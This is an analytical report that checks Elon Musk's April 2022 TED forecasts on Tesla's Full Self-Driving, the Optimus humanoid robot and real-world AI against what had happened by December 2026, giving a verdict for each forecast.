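# Elon Musk's TED 2022 forecasts on self-driving, Optimus and AI, scored against what happened

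## What Musk said at TED in April 2022 and how it can be scored

In April 2022 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recorded two conversations with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, a nonprofit that holds conferences and puts the talks online. Musk forecast that Tesla would solve self-driving that year and that Optimus, a humanoid robot Tesla had announced the summer before, would be "bigger than the car". Musk said both depended on "real-world AI", meaning AI that can perceive ordinary physical surroundings and act in them without explicit instructions. Some of the forecasts had dates that have since passed, one runs until 2032, and several have no date.

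### The two recordings

Anderson and Musk recorded the first conversation (the factory interview) on 6 April at Tesla's new factory in Austin, Texas, a day before its opening party. It was a backup, because Anderson did not know whether Musk would make it to Vancouver for the TED2022 conference the following week, as Tesla North's *Watch Elon Musk’s TED Interview from Giga Texas* (2022) reported. Musk did attend, and the two talked live on stage on 14 April (the Vancouver interview). TED published the whole factory interview three days later. TED lists the factory interview at 66 minutes and the Vancouver video at 53 minutes.

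The live conversation contains few of the forecasts. News of Musk's bid for Twitter had just broken, and Twitter took up much of the time. Vanian (2022) reports in *Elon Musk’s wild interview today had him raging* that Musk also attacked the US Securities and Exchange Commission, recalled "three years of hell" at Tesla and talked about having Asperger's syndrome. TED's chapter list for *Elon Musk talks Twitter, Tesla and how his brain works* shows no chapter on self-driving or Optimus in the live part.

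The Vancouver audience heard about those subjects in an excerpt of the factory interview, which Anderson played before Musk came on. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022) gives the excerpt's length as about eight minutes. TED's chapter marks leave slightly over ten minutes for it, which may include some of Anderson's own talking.

The excerpt contained the "this year" forecast. *The back story to Elon Musk's TED talk was Elon Musk* (Mac, 2022) reports that in the video shown before the live discussion, Musk named 2022 as the year Tesla's vehicles would achieve full self-driving. *Elon Musk Interview at Tesla's Gigafactory* (Coconote, 2024), a set of machine-made notes on the Vancouver video, also lists his confidence in safer-than-human driving "this year". The notes show that the audience heard about Optimus, robots in the home, jobs and a coming age of abundance. On TED's chapter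 list for the full factory interview, these subjects and self-driving run for nearly twenty minutes, so the Vancouver audience saw at most about half of that stretch. The phrase "bigger than the car" comes within it, at 21:46, but Coconote's notes do not list it, so the full interview is the safe source for the phrase.

Quotations also need checking for wording and source. Musk Words' *Elon Musk* (2022), a machine transcript of the factory interview, renders the "false dawns" of self-driving as "false storms". Tesla North's article on the same interview quotes Musk as saying Optimus might be ready for "moderate volume production" towards the end of 2023, but he said that to Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, not to TED.

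### What Tesla had in April 2022

Tesla was selling a $12,000 software option called Full Self-Driving (FSD), a name that described what the company hoped the software would do. The version on the road, FSD Beta, could steer, brake and make turns on city streets, but the driver had to watch the road throughout and was responsible for whatever the car did. Musk told Anderson that over 100,000 people were in the beta programme. Most were in the United States, with a small number in Canada, according to The Driven (2022), and Tesla planned to open the programme that year to every North American customer who had paid for FSD.

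The usual yardstick for such systems comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels:

- Level 0: the human drives, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking.
- Level 1: the car either steers or controls its speed.
- Level 2: the car does both, and the human must supervise all the time.
- Level 3: the car drives itself in certain conditions. The human may look away but must take over when the car signals.
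- Level 4: the car needs no human backup, within limits such as a particular city or fair weather.
- Level 5: the same, without the limits.

FSD Beta was a Level 2 system, which means a human had to supervise it. Unsupervised driving, where nobody has to watch the road or be ready to take over, starts at Level 4. The levels describe what the human still has to do, not how well the car drives. A car that goes a month without its driver touching the wheel is still at Level 2 if the driver had to watch the road the whole time.

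Optimus was at a much earlier stage. Tesla had announced it in August 2021 with a performer dancing in a robot suit, and by April 2022 had not shown a working prototype.

### A forecast that came true and one that failed

Musk brought up his own record before Anderson did. Early in the factory interview, before estimating Tesla's share of the batteries the world will need, he asked people not to hold him to such guesses. He complained that in five years "some jerk" would write an article saying that Elon had promised this and it hadn't happened. When Anderson turned to artificial intelligence a few minutes later, he referred back to that complaint, warned Musk that he might be about to annoy him, and presented two old forecasts together.

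The first prediction dated from 2014, when Musk said Tesla would be making about half a million cars a year by 2020. Anderson recalled that people scoffed because no carmaker had grown at anything like that rate since Henry Ford and the Model T. He put the 2020 figure at about 510,000, and Musk called it "almost exactly half a million".

Musk made the second forecast at TED in April 2017. SmartCompany reported at the time that he was confident a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York "fully autonomous" by the end of that year. The drive did not happen that year. In 2022, Anderson described the forecast as a drive "without any intervention", and Musk did not dispute the miss. "I don't wanna blow your mind, but I'm not always right," he said, before explaining that progress in self-driving keeps levelling off just when the problem looks nearly solved.

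These two forecasts are very easy to score because each has a date and an outcome anyone could check, a specific number of cars in one case and a particular drive in the other. Most of what Musk went on to say about robots and AI is less specific.

Musk also told Anderson that, of his predictions, the media "report all the wrong ones and ignore all the right ones". That is a fair worry, so this report selects forecasts by subject rather than by how they turned out. It covers everything of substance that he forecast in the factory interview about self-driving, Optimus and AI, and leaves out his timetables for batteries, SpaceX's rockets and Neuralink's brain implants. Musk also argued that with a radical technology, what matters is "that it happened at all", even if it came a few years late. That is harder to accept, because a forecast with no deadline can never be proved wrong, and anyone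 who paid $12,000 for FSD in 2022 had good reason to care about the year.

### The claims

The quotations below are Musk's words in the factory interview, without the stammers. All the deadlines count from April 2022.

| Subject | Musk's words | Deadline | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving | "we will solve it this year"; on doing better than the average person, "I think we will exceed that this year" | End of 2022 | Strict: Teslas drive unsupervised, with fewer accidents than the average driver. Lenient: in many cities, Teslas under supervision usually finish trips without intervention, with fewer accidents than the average driver |
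| Optimus prototype | "an interesting prototype sometime this year" | End of 2022 | Tesla shows a working humanoid robot |
| Useful Optimus | "might have something useful next year", "quite likely within at least two years" | End of 2023 for "might"; April 2024 (strict) or end of 2024 (lenient) for "quite likely" | Strict: robots regularly do work of value without a human steering them remotely. Lenient: the same, with remote help |
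| Sale to households | "less than ten years" | April 2032 | A private buyer can order an Optimus and receive it |
| Price | "less than a car or at least equivalent to a cheap car" | None; Musk expected the first units to be expensive | The price of an Optimus against the price of a cheap car |
| Importance | "bigger than the car" | None | Depends on the measure |
| Real-world AI | "the only way to solve full self-driving"; a car's AI can "generalize" to a robot on legs | None | Software from Tesla's cars lets Optimus do useful things without explicit instructions |
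| Jobs | "still a shortage of labor even in the future" | None | Vacancies against unemployment once robots are in wide use |
| Abundance | goods and services "available to anyone who wants them" | None | Prices, and who can afford what |
| Danger from AI | superintelligence that "decouples from a collective human will" | None | AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them |

Musk also called for a government agency to regulate AI, but that was a recommendation, so it can't be scored. The dollar figures in the Optimus passage, such as $50,000 at first and $20,000 a few years later, were Anderson's. Musk, answering a question about cost, spoke only of "the cost", and the robot's selling price may be much higher than its production cost.

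The self-driving row needs two readings because "solve" can mean two things, and Musk had used both. In 2015 he told Fortune (2015) that by full autonomy he meant Level 4 with a lower probability of an accident than a person has. At TED in 2017, according to Musk Wiki's *TED2017*, he described the key threshold as how much better than a person the system must be "before you can rely on it". The factory interview fits that pattern, since he explained "solve it" straight away by comparing the probability of an accident with the average person's. (Taken literally, to "exceed" that probability would mean crashing more often. He plainly meant the opposite.)

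The lenient reading also has a precedent from 2019, when Musk said he was certain Tesla would be "feature-complete" that year. According to Safe Home Alabama's *Elon Musk Doubled Down on a Bold Claim He Made*, this meant a car that could complete a whole trip without intervention while the driver still paid attention. In the factory interview, Anderson softened the 2022 forecast to say that in many cities and circumstances, if not all, the car would drive without interventions and more safely than a human. Musk answered "Yes", but neither man said whether somebody would still have to be watching.

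The strict reading seems better, because few people would call self-driving solved if the customer still has to supervise the car. The Driven offered a third, weaker reading in May 2022, when it wrote that Musk's target was probably a "wide release" of FSD Beta. That would be a poor test even for a generous judge, because a release only shows how many people have the software, not how well it drives.

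### The scoring rules

Each forecast gets its verdict at its deadline. Where the wording allows two readings, both count, and Anderson's paraphrases count only where Musk agreed to them. There are five possible verdicts:

- Met: the strict test came true in time.
- Partly met: only the lenient test came true in time, or only part of a claim that had several parts.
- Missed: the deadline passed and neither happened. Later success is worth reporting, but it does not change the verdict.
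- Still open: the deadline falls after December 2026, or the claim has a clear test but no date and the event has not happened yet.
- Cannot be scored: no observable fact would settle it.

"Still open" flatters the undated claims a little, since they can succeed but can never fail.

"Bigger than the car" is also ambiguous because it could refer to units sold, revenue or stock-market value. Suppose that in some future year Tesla sells three million robots at $20,000 each and two million cars at $40,000 each. The robot would be bigger by units sold, but the car would be bigger by revenue, with $80 billion against $60 billion. By stock-market value, the robot could be ahead before Tesla had sold one, if enough investors believed the forecast. "The car" could also mean either Tesla's car business or the car as an invention, which would be much harder to surpass.

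So someone has to choose a measure before scoring the forecast. Revenue is the most natural choice, and Musk has since used it himself. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he put Optimus's long-term revenue above $10 trillion. An accountant could check whether Optimus brings in more revenue than Tesla's cars in a given year, but Musk didn't specify a year in his 2022 remark.

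## The forecast that Tesla would solve self-driving in 2022

Musk had just described how progress on self-driving kept stalling, and Anderson asked whether Tesla's latest software design had a chance of avoiding another stall. Musk warned that his answer might be "infamous last words", then said he was "confident that we will solve it this year". He meant that the car would be less likely than the average person to have an accident.

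Anderson pressed Musk twice more. He suggested that Musk was "not certain, but pretty confident", and Musk didn't object. When Anderson asked whether the data supported a date that year, Musk said "That's what it seems like". Musk admitted that they could be talking again a year later with the forecast still unfulfilled, but said "I think this is the year". He gave no probability and didn't make the forecast depend on regulators.

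### The evidence Musk offered

Musk's technical argument was that Tesla almost had a "high quality unified vector space", a single three-dimensional model of everything around the car. Tesla's older software had looked for objects in separate still images, which are often ambiguous. The new software combined video from all eight cameras, so it could use a few seconds of movement to resolve the ambiguity.

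To train it, Tesla needed video in which the cars, lane lines and drivable road had been marked. Workers at first took several hours to label ten seconds of video, so Tesla wrote software to do most of the labelling. People corrected its mistakes, and the corrections improved the software. Musk said the car also needed a memory to predict that a pedestrian who walked behind a truck would come out the other side.

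He had everyday evidence too. His own car drove him around Austin "most of the time with no interventions", and he pointed to the videos that some of the 100,000-odd beta testers were posting online. Anderson replied that some of the videos were "a little terrifying", because the car occasionally veered off, and Musk agreed. (Both Musk Words and another machine transcript, Coconote's *Elon Musk's Optimistic Vision for Future Technologies*, follow this with "It's still better", which may be a mishearing of "It's still beta".)

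The Austin drives were weak evidence for a claim about accidents. A driver who makes two trips a day and has to step in on one trip in ten would intervene about 73 times a year. An average American driver has a crash serious enough for a police report about once in several decades. Most interventions don't prevent a crash, but a car that finishes most of its trips unaided can still be far more dangerous than a human driver if nobody is watching.

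Lists of Musk's predictions often give a different quotation for April 2022, "I think we will achieve that this year". It comes from Tesla's earnings call on 20 April, two weeks after the factory interview, and "that" refers to cameras and neural networks at least as capable as a human driver. On the January call he had said he would be "shocked" if Tesla did not achieve self-driving safer than a human that year. By August he was aiming for "wide release" of self-driving in the United States by the end of the year, and The Driven had interpreted his target the same way in May.

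### The flattening curves

Musk blamed the earlier misses on uneven progress. Each new design improves the car quickly at first, so anyone who extrapolates from that early rate expects to reach the goal soon. Progress then flattens like a logarithmic curve as the engineers reach what Musk called a local maximum, where more work on the same design gains little. When they switch to another design, improvement is fast again and the goal again looks close. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD Beta now has over 100k drivers in the program* quotes his phrase for this pattern, "so many false dawns".

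When progress slows over time, a straight-line forecast gets worse the further away the goal is. Suppose a design gains its first 40 points in three months, and each further 40 points takes twice as long as the 40 before. (The score after *t* months is 40 × log₂(1 + *t*/3).) A straight line through the first three months reaches 80 points in month 6, but the design takes nine months. For a goal of 200 points, the line gives 15 months, but the design takes 3 + 6 + 12 + 24 + 48 = 93 months, about six times as long.

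This is a plausible account of the misses, but it should have made Musk less confident about 2022. If every false dawn looks like the real one, fast progress in early 2022 was poor evidence that Tesla would succeed. Anderson pointed out that a sceptic would say Musk had spent five years promising self-driving within a year or two. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude rule for such a run, puts the chance of success after five straight failures at 1 in 7. To get from there to 80%, a modest reading of "confident", Musk needed evidence 24 times as likely in a year when Tesla succeeded as in another false dawn, and fast progress with a new design was much weaker evidence than that.

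Even if Musk was right that the last design stalled because it relied on still images, and that Tesla had fixed this, he couldn't tell from that where the next design would stall. Tesla went on to replace much of the 2022 design as well. Version 12 of FSD, which reached customers widely in early 2024, used a neural network trained on video instead of hand-written code for most driving decisions on city streets.

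Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a harsher explanation. Without naming Tesla, it called developing a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", according to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo is a competitor, however. Tesla has since put some cars on the road without a driver, so the approach has not failed completely.

### Aggressive deadlines and the press

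CleanTechnica's *A Future Worth Getting Excited About* (2022) took the flattening curves as a reason to treat Musk's dates as goals rather than promises. Musk gave a similar defence. When Anderson asked whether he set aggressive dates on purpose to drive people on, he said he wanted internal timelines to be as aggressive as possible. He compared schedules to a gas, because work expands to fill the time available and very rarely finishes early.

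That is a sensible way to run an engineering team, though it can be hard on the engineers. It doesn't justify giving the public the same kind of date. A team given a barely possible deadline will most likely finish after it, and an honest forecast would include that delay. Musk told TED's audience he was confident about 2022 and didn't describe it as an ambitious internal target.

Musk complained that the press reports only his misses, and gave the example of Tesla's vehicle growth, which he had forecast at 50% and which reached 80%. That was a real success, and Anderson had just credited him with another. But successes with car production don't help much in judging a self-driving date, and selective reporting doesn't explain his record on self-driving, because nearly all his dated forecasts about it between 2013 and early 2021 had failed. He admitted that he wasn't sure of his exact track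 record and that more of his predictions came late than early.

Tesla investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud by making misleading statements about when self-driving would arrive. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit, accepting Tesla's argument that such statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism. The dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not bar the investors from trying again. The ruling did not assess whether the forecasts were accurate. Musk's forecast to Anderson was less vague than most puffery, since he gave a year and compared self-driving with the average driver.

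### The verdict at the end of 2022

Tesla did achieve the wide release in November 2022, when it opened the FSD beta to every buyer of the package in North America. Until then, owners who had paid for FSD also needed a high score on Tesla's measure of safe driving to use it. The software still required a driver to watch the road, so on the strict reading the forecast is **missed**.

The lenient reading, which allows driver supervision, is harder to score because it requires evidence on both interventions and accidents. Tesla didn't publish how often drivers had to intervene, so outsiders could judge this only from videos and anecdotes.

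In early 2023, Tesla reported about three million miles per crash for cars using FSD Beta, several times the US average. This is the best evidence in Musk's favour, but it measures the software and an attentive driver together. If the car steers towards a kerb and the driver grabs the wheel, the mile still counts as safe. The comparison also favoured Tesla because its cars were newer than the average American car.

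In February 2023 Tesla recalled more than 360,000 vehicles over the safety of FSD Beta (Fortune, 2023). US regulators had found that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane or enter a junction without coming to a full stop at the stop sign. Tesla fixed the cars with an over-the-air software update. The faults affected ordinary city manoeuvres and were present in the software in use when Musk's deadline passed.

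Musk kept pushing back the date by which Tesla would beat human drivers on accidents. In July 2023 he thought Tesla would be "better than human by the end of this year", and added that he might be wrong again. According to TweakTown's *Elon Musk says Tesla will be 100x safer than human drivers* (2025), he then expected to pass much the same test in the second quarter of 2025. He probably wouldn't have kept forecasting this if Tesla had achieved it in 2022. The forecast is therefore also **missed** on the lenient reading, though this is less certain because the intervention data that could settle it are not public.

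### Robotaxi

Tesla's first public service without a driver at the wheel was Robotaxi, its ride-hailing business. Fortune reported that Musk had announced plans in January 2025 to launch unsupervised FSD in Austin by June. The service opened there on 22 June 2025 for invited passengers, with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Musk got the date right, but the cars were still supervised. Five days later, by Musk's account, a Model Y drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer with nobody on board, a day before the date he had given earlier that month. Tesla then put the car back on the supervised software.

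His longer-range forecasts continued to fail. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) quotes him saying in July 2025 that Tesla would probably have autonomous ride-hailing for "half the population of the U.S." by the end of that year, which did not happen.

Tesla began giving rides in Austin with no employee in the car in January 2026. The service expanded slowly. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is often sharply critical of Musk, reported that Tesla had about 30 unsupervised cars in three cities by July. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision.

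By October the service covered six US metropolitan areas. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, describes most of the zones as small parts of their cities, where the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely avoid highways. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still had a safety driver. Tesla reported a total of nearly two million unsupervised miles.

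That total is hard to reconcile with the smallest estimates of the fleet. *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week* (Lambert, 2026) put the fleet at about two dozen cars in August. To cover nearly two million miles between January and October, 24 cars would each have had to average about 300 miles a day, which is a lot on slow city streets. Either the fleet had grown quickly by October or the estimate was low.

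Two million miles are also too few to show whether the cars are better than people at avoiding fatal crashes, because in the United States about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. Minor crashes are common enough to compare, but that requires detailed data, which Electrek has urged Tesla to publish.

In September Tesla began adding the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to the Austin service. In November it announced that private buyers could have one by the end of 2026 for about $30,000, plus about $300 a month for the software. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that on 3 December Musk admitted Tesla was "a little bit slow on selling Cybercab" because the car has no controls. The car runs only inside mapped zones, so an owner could not take it anywhere else.

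### The cars customers already own

Musk's forecast was about cars like the ones Tesla was selling to the public, and as of early December 2026 those cars still need a driver who watches the road. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said in October that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. As Lambert notes, this would start with owners adding their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only where Robotaxi already operates.

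Musk has been more optimistic. On 16 November he wrote that trials with customers' cars "may start" in December (Schock 2026, *Tesla*). At the shareholder meeting on 3 December he said he was 99% confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Ehsan points out that this was Musk's personal forecast, not company guidance, and that regulators in each country would still have to agree.

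Most of the Teslas on the road at the time of the TED interview have a computer called HW3 (Hardware 3), which Musk conceded in April 2026 could not run unsupervised FSD. Tesla put HW3 in cars built between about 2019 and 2023, and some four million of them are still in use. At the December meeting Musk gave a new reason for the limitation, which was memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) explains this in detail. A neural network has to read an enormous number of stored values many times a second, so low bandwidth limits how large a network the car can run.

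Tesla designed HW3 to have about a third of the bandwidth of its successor, AI4. Musk said it actually has about an eighth, and blamed a component licensed from another company. IT之家 calculated that an eighth of AI4's 224 gigabytes per second is 28, roughly 40% of the 68 that Tesla had advertised for HW3. Musk did not say when Tesla found the fault, so it's unclear whether anyone there knew of it in April 2022.

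Better software alone will not make the 2022 forecast come true in HW3 cars. Tesla announced a hardware upgrade in April 2026, but *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) describes that plan as effectively dead. Owners instead get a reduced version of FSD 14, which still requires supervision, and may be offered a discount on a new car or a transfer of their FSD package. Tesla had not published the terms.

### How late

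On 6 April 2022 Musk was looking about nine months ahead. The table compares that with how long each step has taken since.

| Step | Date | Months since the interview | Multiple of nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's deadline | 31 December 2022 | 9 | 1 |
| Robotaxi opens, with safety monitors | 22 June 2025 | 38 | 4.3 |
| First Robotaxi rides with no employee in the car | January 2026 | 45 | 5 |
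| Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Not by 6 December 2026 | More than 56 | More than 6.2 |
| Tesla's new target for customers' cars | April to June 2027 | 60 to 63 | 6.7 to 7 |

Musk's forecast was about three years late if the January 2026 rides count as meeting it, but those rides involved a few cars that Tesla owned and ran itself. Someone who bought FSD in 2022 is still waiting for self-driving almost four years after the deadline. In the factory interview, Anderson doubted that a general rule such as doubling or tripling Musk's timelines could work, since some things are harder to predict than others. Even tripling this timeline would have given a date of summer 2024, a year before Robotaxi carried its first passenger.

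## The forecasts for the Optimus robot

Tesla produced the Optimus prototype on time but not the useful robot that Musk expected to follow it. His forecasts about household sales, price and importance are still open.

### The prototype

Musk forecast "an interesting prototype sometime this year" for 2022. On 30 September, at an event in Palo Alto, a robot with exposed wiring walked on stage and waved. Musk said it was the first time the robot had walked on stage without a tether, according to Fortune (2022). Tesla also played a video of the robot carrying boxes and placing a metal bar in what looked like a factory machine, but the robot did not do these tasks live. Staff then pushed out a sleeker robot that was closer to the intended product but could not yet walk.

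Many roboticists were unimpressed. Boston Dynamics' Atlas had done a backflip five years earlier, and Cynthia Yeung, a robotics specialist, wrote on Twitter that nothing Tesla had shown was cutting edge. She also questioned the five-fingered hand, since warehouse robots usually need only two or three fingers. That was a good objection, because Tesla is still having trouble with the hand four years later.

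The forecast is **met**, since Musk hadn't promised a cutting-edge robot. A walking robot by September was quick progress, because Tesla's employees said at the event that they had been working on Optimus for six to eight months. The work was therefore about two months old at most when Musk gave the factory interview.

### Useful work

Musk then said that Tesla "might have something useful next year", and "quite likely within at least two years". He presumably meant "at most" two years. The first units would do "dangerous, boring, repetitive" jobs. The "might" claim is hard to prove wrong, so the "quite likely" claim is the better one to score. It gives Tesla until April 2024, or the end of 2024 on a generous reading.

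In 2023 Optimus was still at the demonstration stage. Tesla showed a newer version at its Investor Day in March, where Musk predicted that humanoid robots could eventually outnumber people, as Fortune (2023) reported. In September the company released a video of the robot sorting coloured blocks.

The best evidence for Musk's forecast comes from mid-2024. Tesla published a video of Optimus sorting battery cells in May, and said in June that two of the robots were working autonomously in a factory. This comes close to meeting the strict test, but it involved only two robots, and Tesla didn't publish how many cells they sorted or how often someone had to step in. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla was not using it in its factories to any material extent, so it seems unlikely that Tesla was using it more in 2024.

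Several of the more impressive demonstrations relied on people. In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then acknowledged that it couldn't yet do this autonomously. That October, robots mixed with guests and served drinks at a Tesla event near Los Angeles, but human operators handled much of the interaction remotely. The lenient test allows remote help, but serving drinks at a launch party isn't regular work. The forecast is **missed** on both readings.

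Musk then set a more specific target on Tesla's January 2025 earnings call, which Fortune transcribed. He said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year. He doubted it would reach that number but expected it to build several thousand, and was confident they would be doing useful things by the end of the year. Tesla has not published the number it built. Omdia, a market research firm, put Tesla's 2025 shipments at about 150. Even several times that number would be far short of the target.

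### Production in 2026

Musk had also told Anderson to expect rapid yearly growth in usefulness and production once there was a useful robot. Production did grow quickly in 2026. Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in May and gave their space at its factory in Fremont, California, to Optimus. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August. Managers hoped to pass 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

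The robots' usefulness has not grown to match. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories do specific programmed tasks under supervision, in tightly controlled areas. Tesla doesn't intend to sell this third version, because the commercial one has to pass stricter durability tests.

On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, Musk said Optimus still needed work on its AI, electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He expected to solve these problems around the end of 2027 and then start deliveries to other companies. Most of a line designed for a million robots a year was in place at Fremont, but he said it would take at least a year to reach that rate, about 20,000 a week.

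In the factory interview, Musk named real-world intelligence and large-scale manufacturing as the missing pieces, and called Tesla "very good" at both. He was right that they would be hard, but he underestimated the rest of the robot, for which he thought Tesla would "just need to design the specialized actuators and sensors" (actuators are the motors and gears that move the joints). In October 2026 he agreed with one of his engineers that the hand was the main hardware problem. A robot's fingers don't heal as skin does, and they have to be both soft enough for delicate objects and tough enough for constant use.

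Tesla also lacks training data for Optimus. Its customers' cars record their driving, but no comparable fleet of robots exists, so the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". Building that fleet would take 10 to 20 weeks at 1,000 robots a week, or 8 to 15 months at 300 a week. A large share of the robots Tesla builds in the next year may therefore never reach a customer.

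Tesla's third-quarter report described the Fremont robots as its first production-quality humanoids. 易 (2026) points out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or revenue and left the entry for Optimus's capacity blank. The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the part in shortest supply limits how many Tesla can make.

### Were rivals any faster?

At least one rival had a humanoid doing useful work by 2024, though in a narrow job, which suggests Musk misjudged his own company more than the whole field. In June 2024 the American company Agility Robotics put its Digit robot to paid work moving plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse for the logistics company GXO. That was two months after the strict deadline for Optimus and well inside the lenient one. In 2025 robots from another American start-up, Figure, loaded sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina.

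Chinese companies are well ahead in shipments. Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, including more than 5,000 from AgiBot and about 4,200 from Unitree. Many of those went to laboratories, schools and shows, so shipments are a poor measure of how much useful work the robots do.

Lambert judges Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng to be at least as far along as Tesla, but says that every humanoid company faces the same problems with hands, durability and AI. Those shared problems explain why Optimus can't yet do most jobs, but not why Tesla had no robot steadily moving boxes by the end of 2024.

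### A robot for the home

Anderson asked when people would be able to buy a robot for their parents for Christmas, and Musk said "less than ten years". Quartz turned this into "mass adoption" in under a decade, which is a much bolder claim. One private buyer who orders an Optimus and receives it by April 2032 would be enough. Tesla has not opened orders, so the forecast is **still open**. (Musk also agreed that most homes would probably have a robot by about 2050.)

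He soon shortened the timetable. At the prototype event in September 2022, he said people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years", which meant by September 2027 at the latest. Tesla now plans to deliver the first robots to businesses around the end of 2027, which would miss that date.

At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026). *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (凤凰网科技, 2026) instead reports that industrial customers would come first and homes would follow as production grew. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) notes that reports of the meeting differed in how they worded the home timeline. Musk had said in October not to expect large sales in 2027.

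The ten-year forecast still has a good chance of coming true. Even if Musk meant that Optimus would be in homes by December 2027, that step could take five times as long as he expects and still beat the ten-year deadline. The forecast of useful work has slipped by a smaller factor. Musk gave it about two years, and it will have taken between five and six if the present target holds. However, his self-driving forecast for customers' cars has already taken more than six times as long as he predicted.

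A home is also harder for a robot than a factory, where Tesla can fence off an area and fix the task in advance. A home robot would usually have to work without an engineer nearby. According to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), Musk said at the December meeting that demonstrations are relatively easy, and that the difficulty is getting a robot to work reliably for a long time without engineers looking after it.

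### The price

Musk expected the first units to be expensive, but thought Optimus would eventually cost "less than a car or at least equivalent to a cheap car" because a car is more complex and costs more to produce. Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* correctly attributes the $25,000 figure to Anderson, who used it to compare a robot with a worker's yearly pay.

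That September, Musk guessed that the robot would cost less than $20,000. He later estimated $20,000 to $30,000 in labour and materials once Tesla is making a million robots a year. In December 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported that the manufacturing cost was approaching Tesla's expected cost of building a Cybercab, its $30,000 robotaxi. If that is right, the robot will cost about as much to make as a cheap car, which fits the weaker half of Musk's forecast but not "less than a car".

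All of these figures are costs, not the price a buyer would pay. Labour and materials leave out design work, the factory, warranty repairs and any profit. Suppose each robot takes $25,000 of labour and materials, and Tesla has spent $10 billion on design and factories. The $10 billion adds $5,000 to the cost of each robot if it is spread over two million robots, but $100,000 if it is spread over the first 100,000. Those early robots would also need more labour.

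The price also depends on what buyers will pay. A business that could replace a worker on $35,000 a year would pay far more than $25,000 for a robot that lasted several years. Tesla would have little reason to charge less until competitors forced it to.

Musk's forecast that Optimus would cost less than a car is also **still open**, because Tesla has not announced a price. It might prove right, since other humanoids already sell for less than most cars. Unitree launched its G1, which is only about 1.3 metres tall, at $16,000 in 2024. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot that its staff can guide remotely through chores it hasn't learned. Neither robot can do what Musk described to Anderson.

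### "Bigger than the car"

Tesla's car is far ahead of Optimus on revenue, units sold and profit. Tesla took in $94.8 billion in 2025 and reported no revenue from Optimus. The table compares the two in the third quarter of 2026, and its car figures come from 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

| Measure | Cars | Optimus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20.56 billion, out of $28.05 billion for all of Tesla | None reported |
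| Units | 486,532 delivered | No reported sales; several hundred built a week in August |
| Profit | 18.1% gross margin, without regulatory credits | None; the robot is an expense |

Tesla's operating income fell 56% from a year earlier as spending on AI and Optimus rose, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*.

Tesla's cars bring in about $82 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. To match that, Tesla would have to sell 2.7 million robots a year at $30,000 each, nearly three times the Fremont line's full capacity.

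At the December meeting, Musk roughly estimated that Optimus could eventually bring in about 80% of Tesla's revenue, the Cybercab about 15%, and everything else 5%. If the rest of Tesla stayed at its present size, Optimus would have to bring in about $450 billion a year to reach 80%, which would mean selling 15 million robots at $30,000 each. Tesla's long-term plans for Fremont and a second line in Texas add up to 11 million robots a year.

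The case for Musk's claim is that employers around the world pay tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages, many times what people spend on new cars. A robot able to do even a tenth of that work could easily bring in more than Tesla's cars do.

Most sceptics would accept that, but they doubt that Tesla can build such a robot soon, or that it would keep the profits if it did. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argued in 2025 that humanoids won't learn to use their hands well from video, because human dexterity depends on touch, which video doesn't record. Many jobs also suit a cheaper machine with wheels and a simple gripper. And if several companies succeed, competition could push prices down towards cost, as it has with many electronic goods.

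The sceptics have the stronger case for the next few years, given the state of the robot's hands and software. The outlook over twenty years is much harder to judge. The revenue claim is **still open**.

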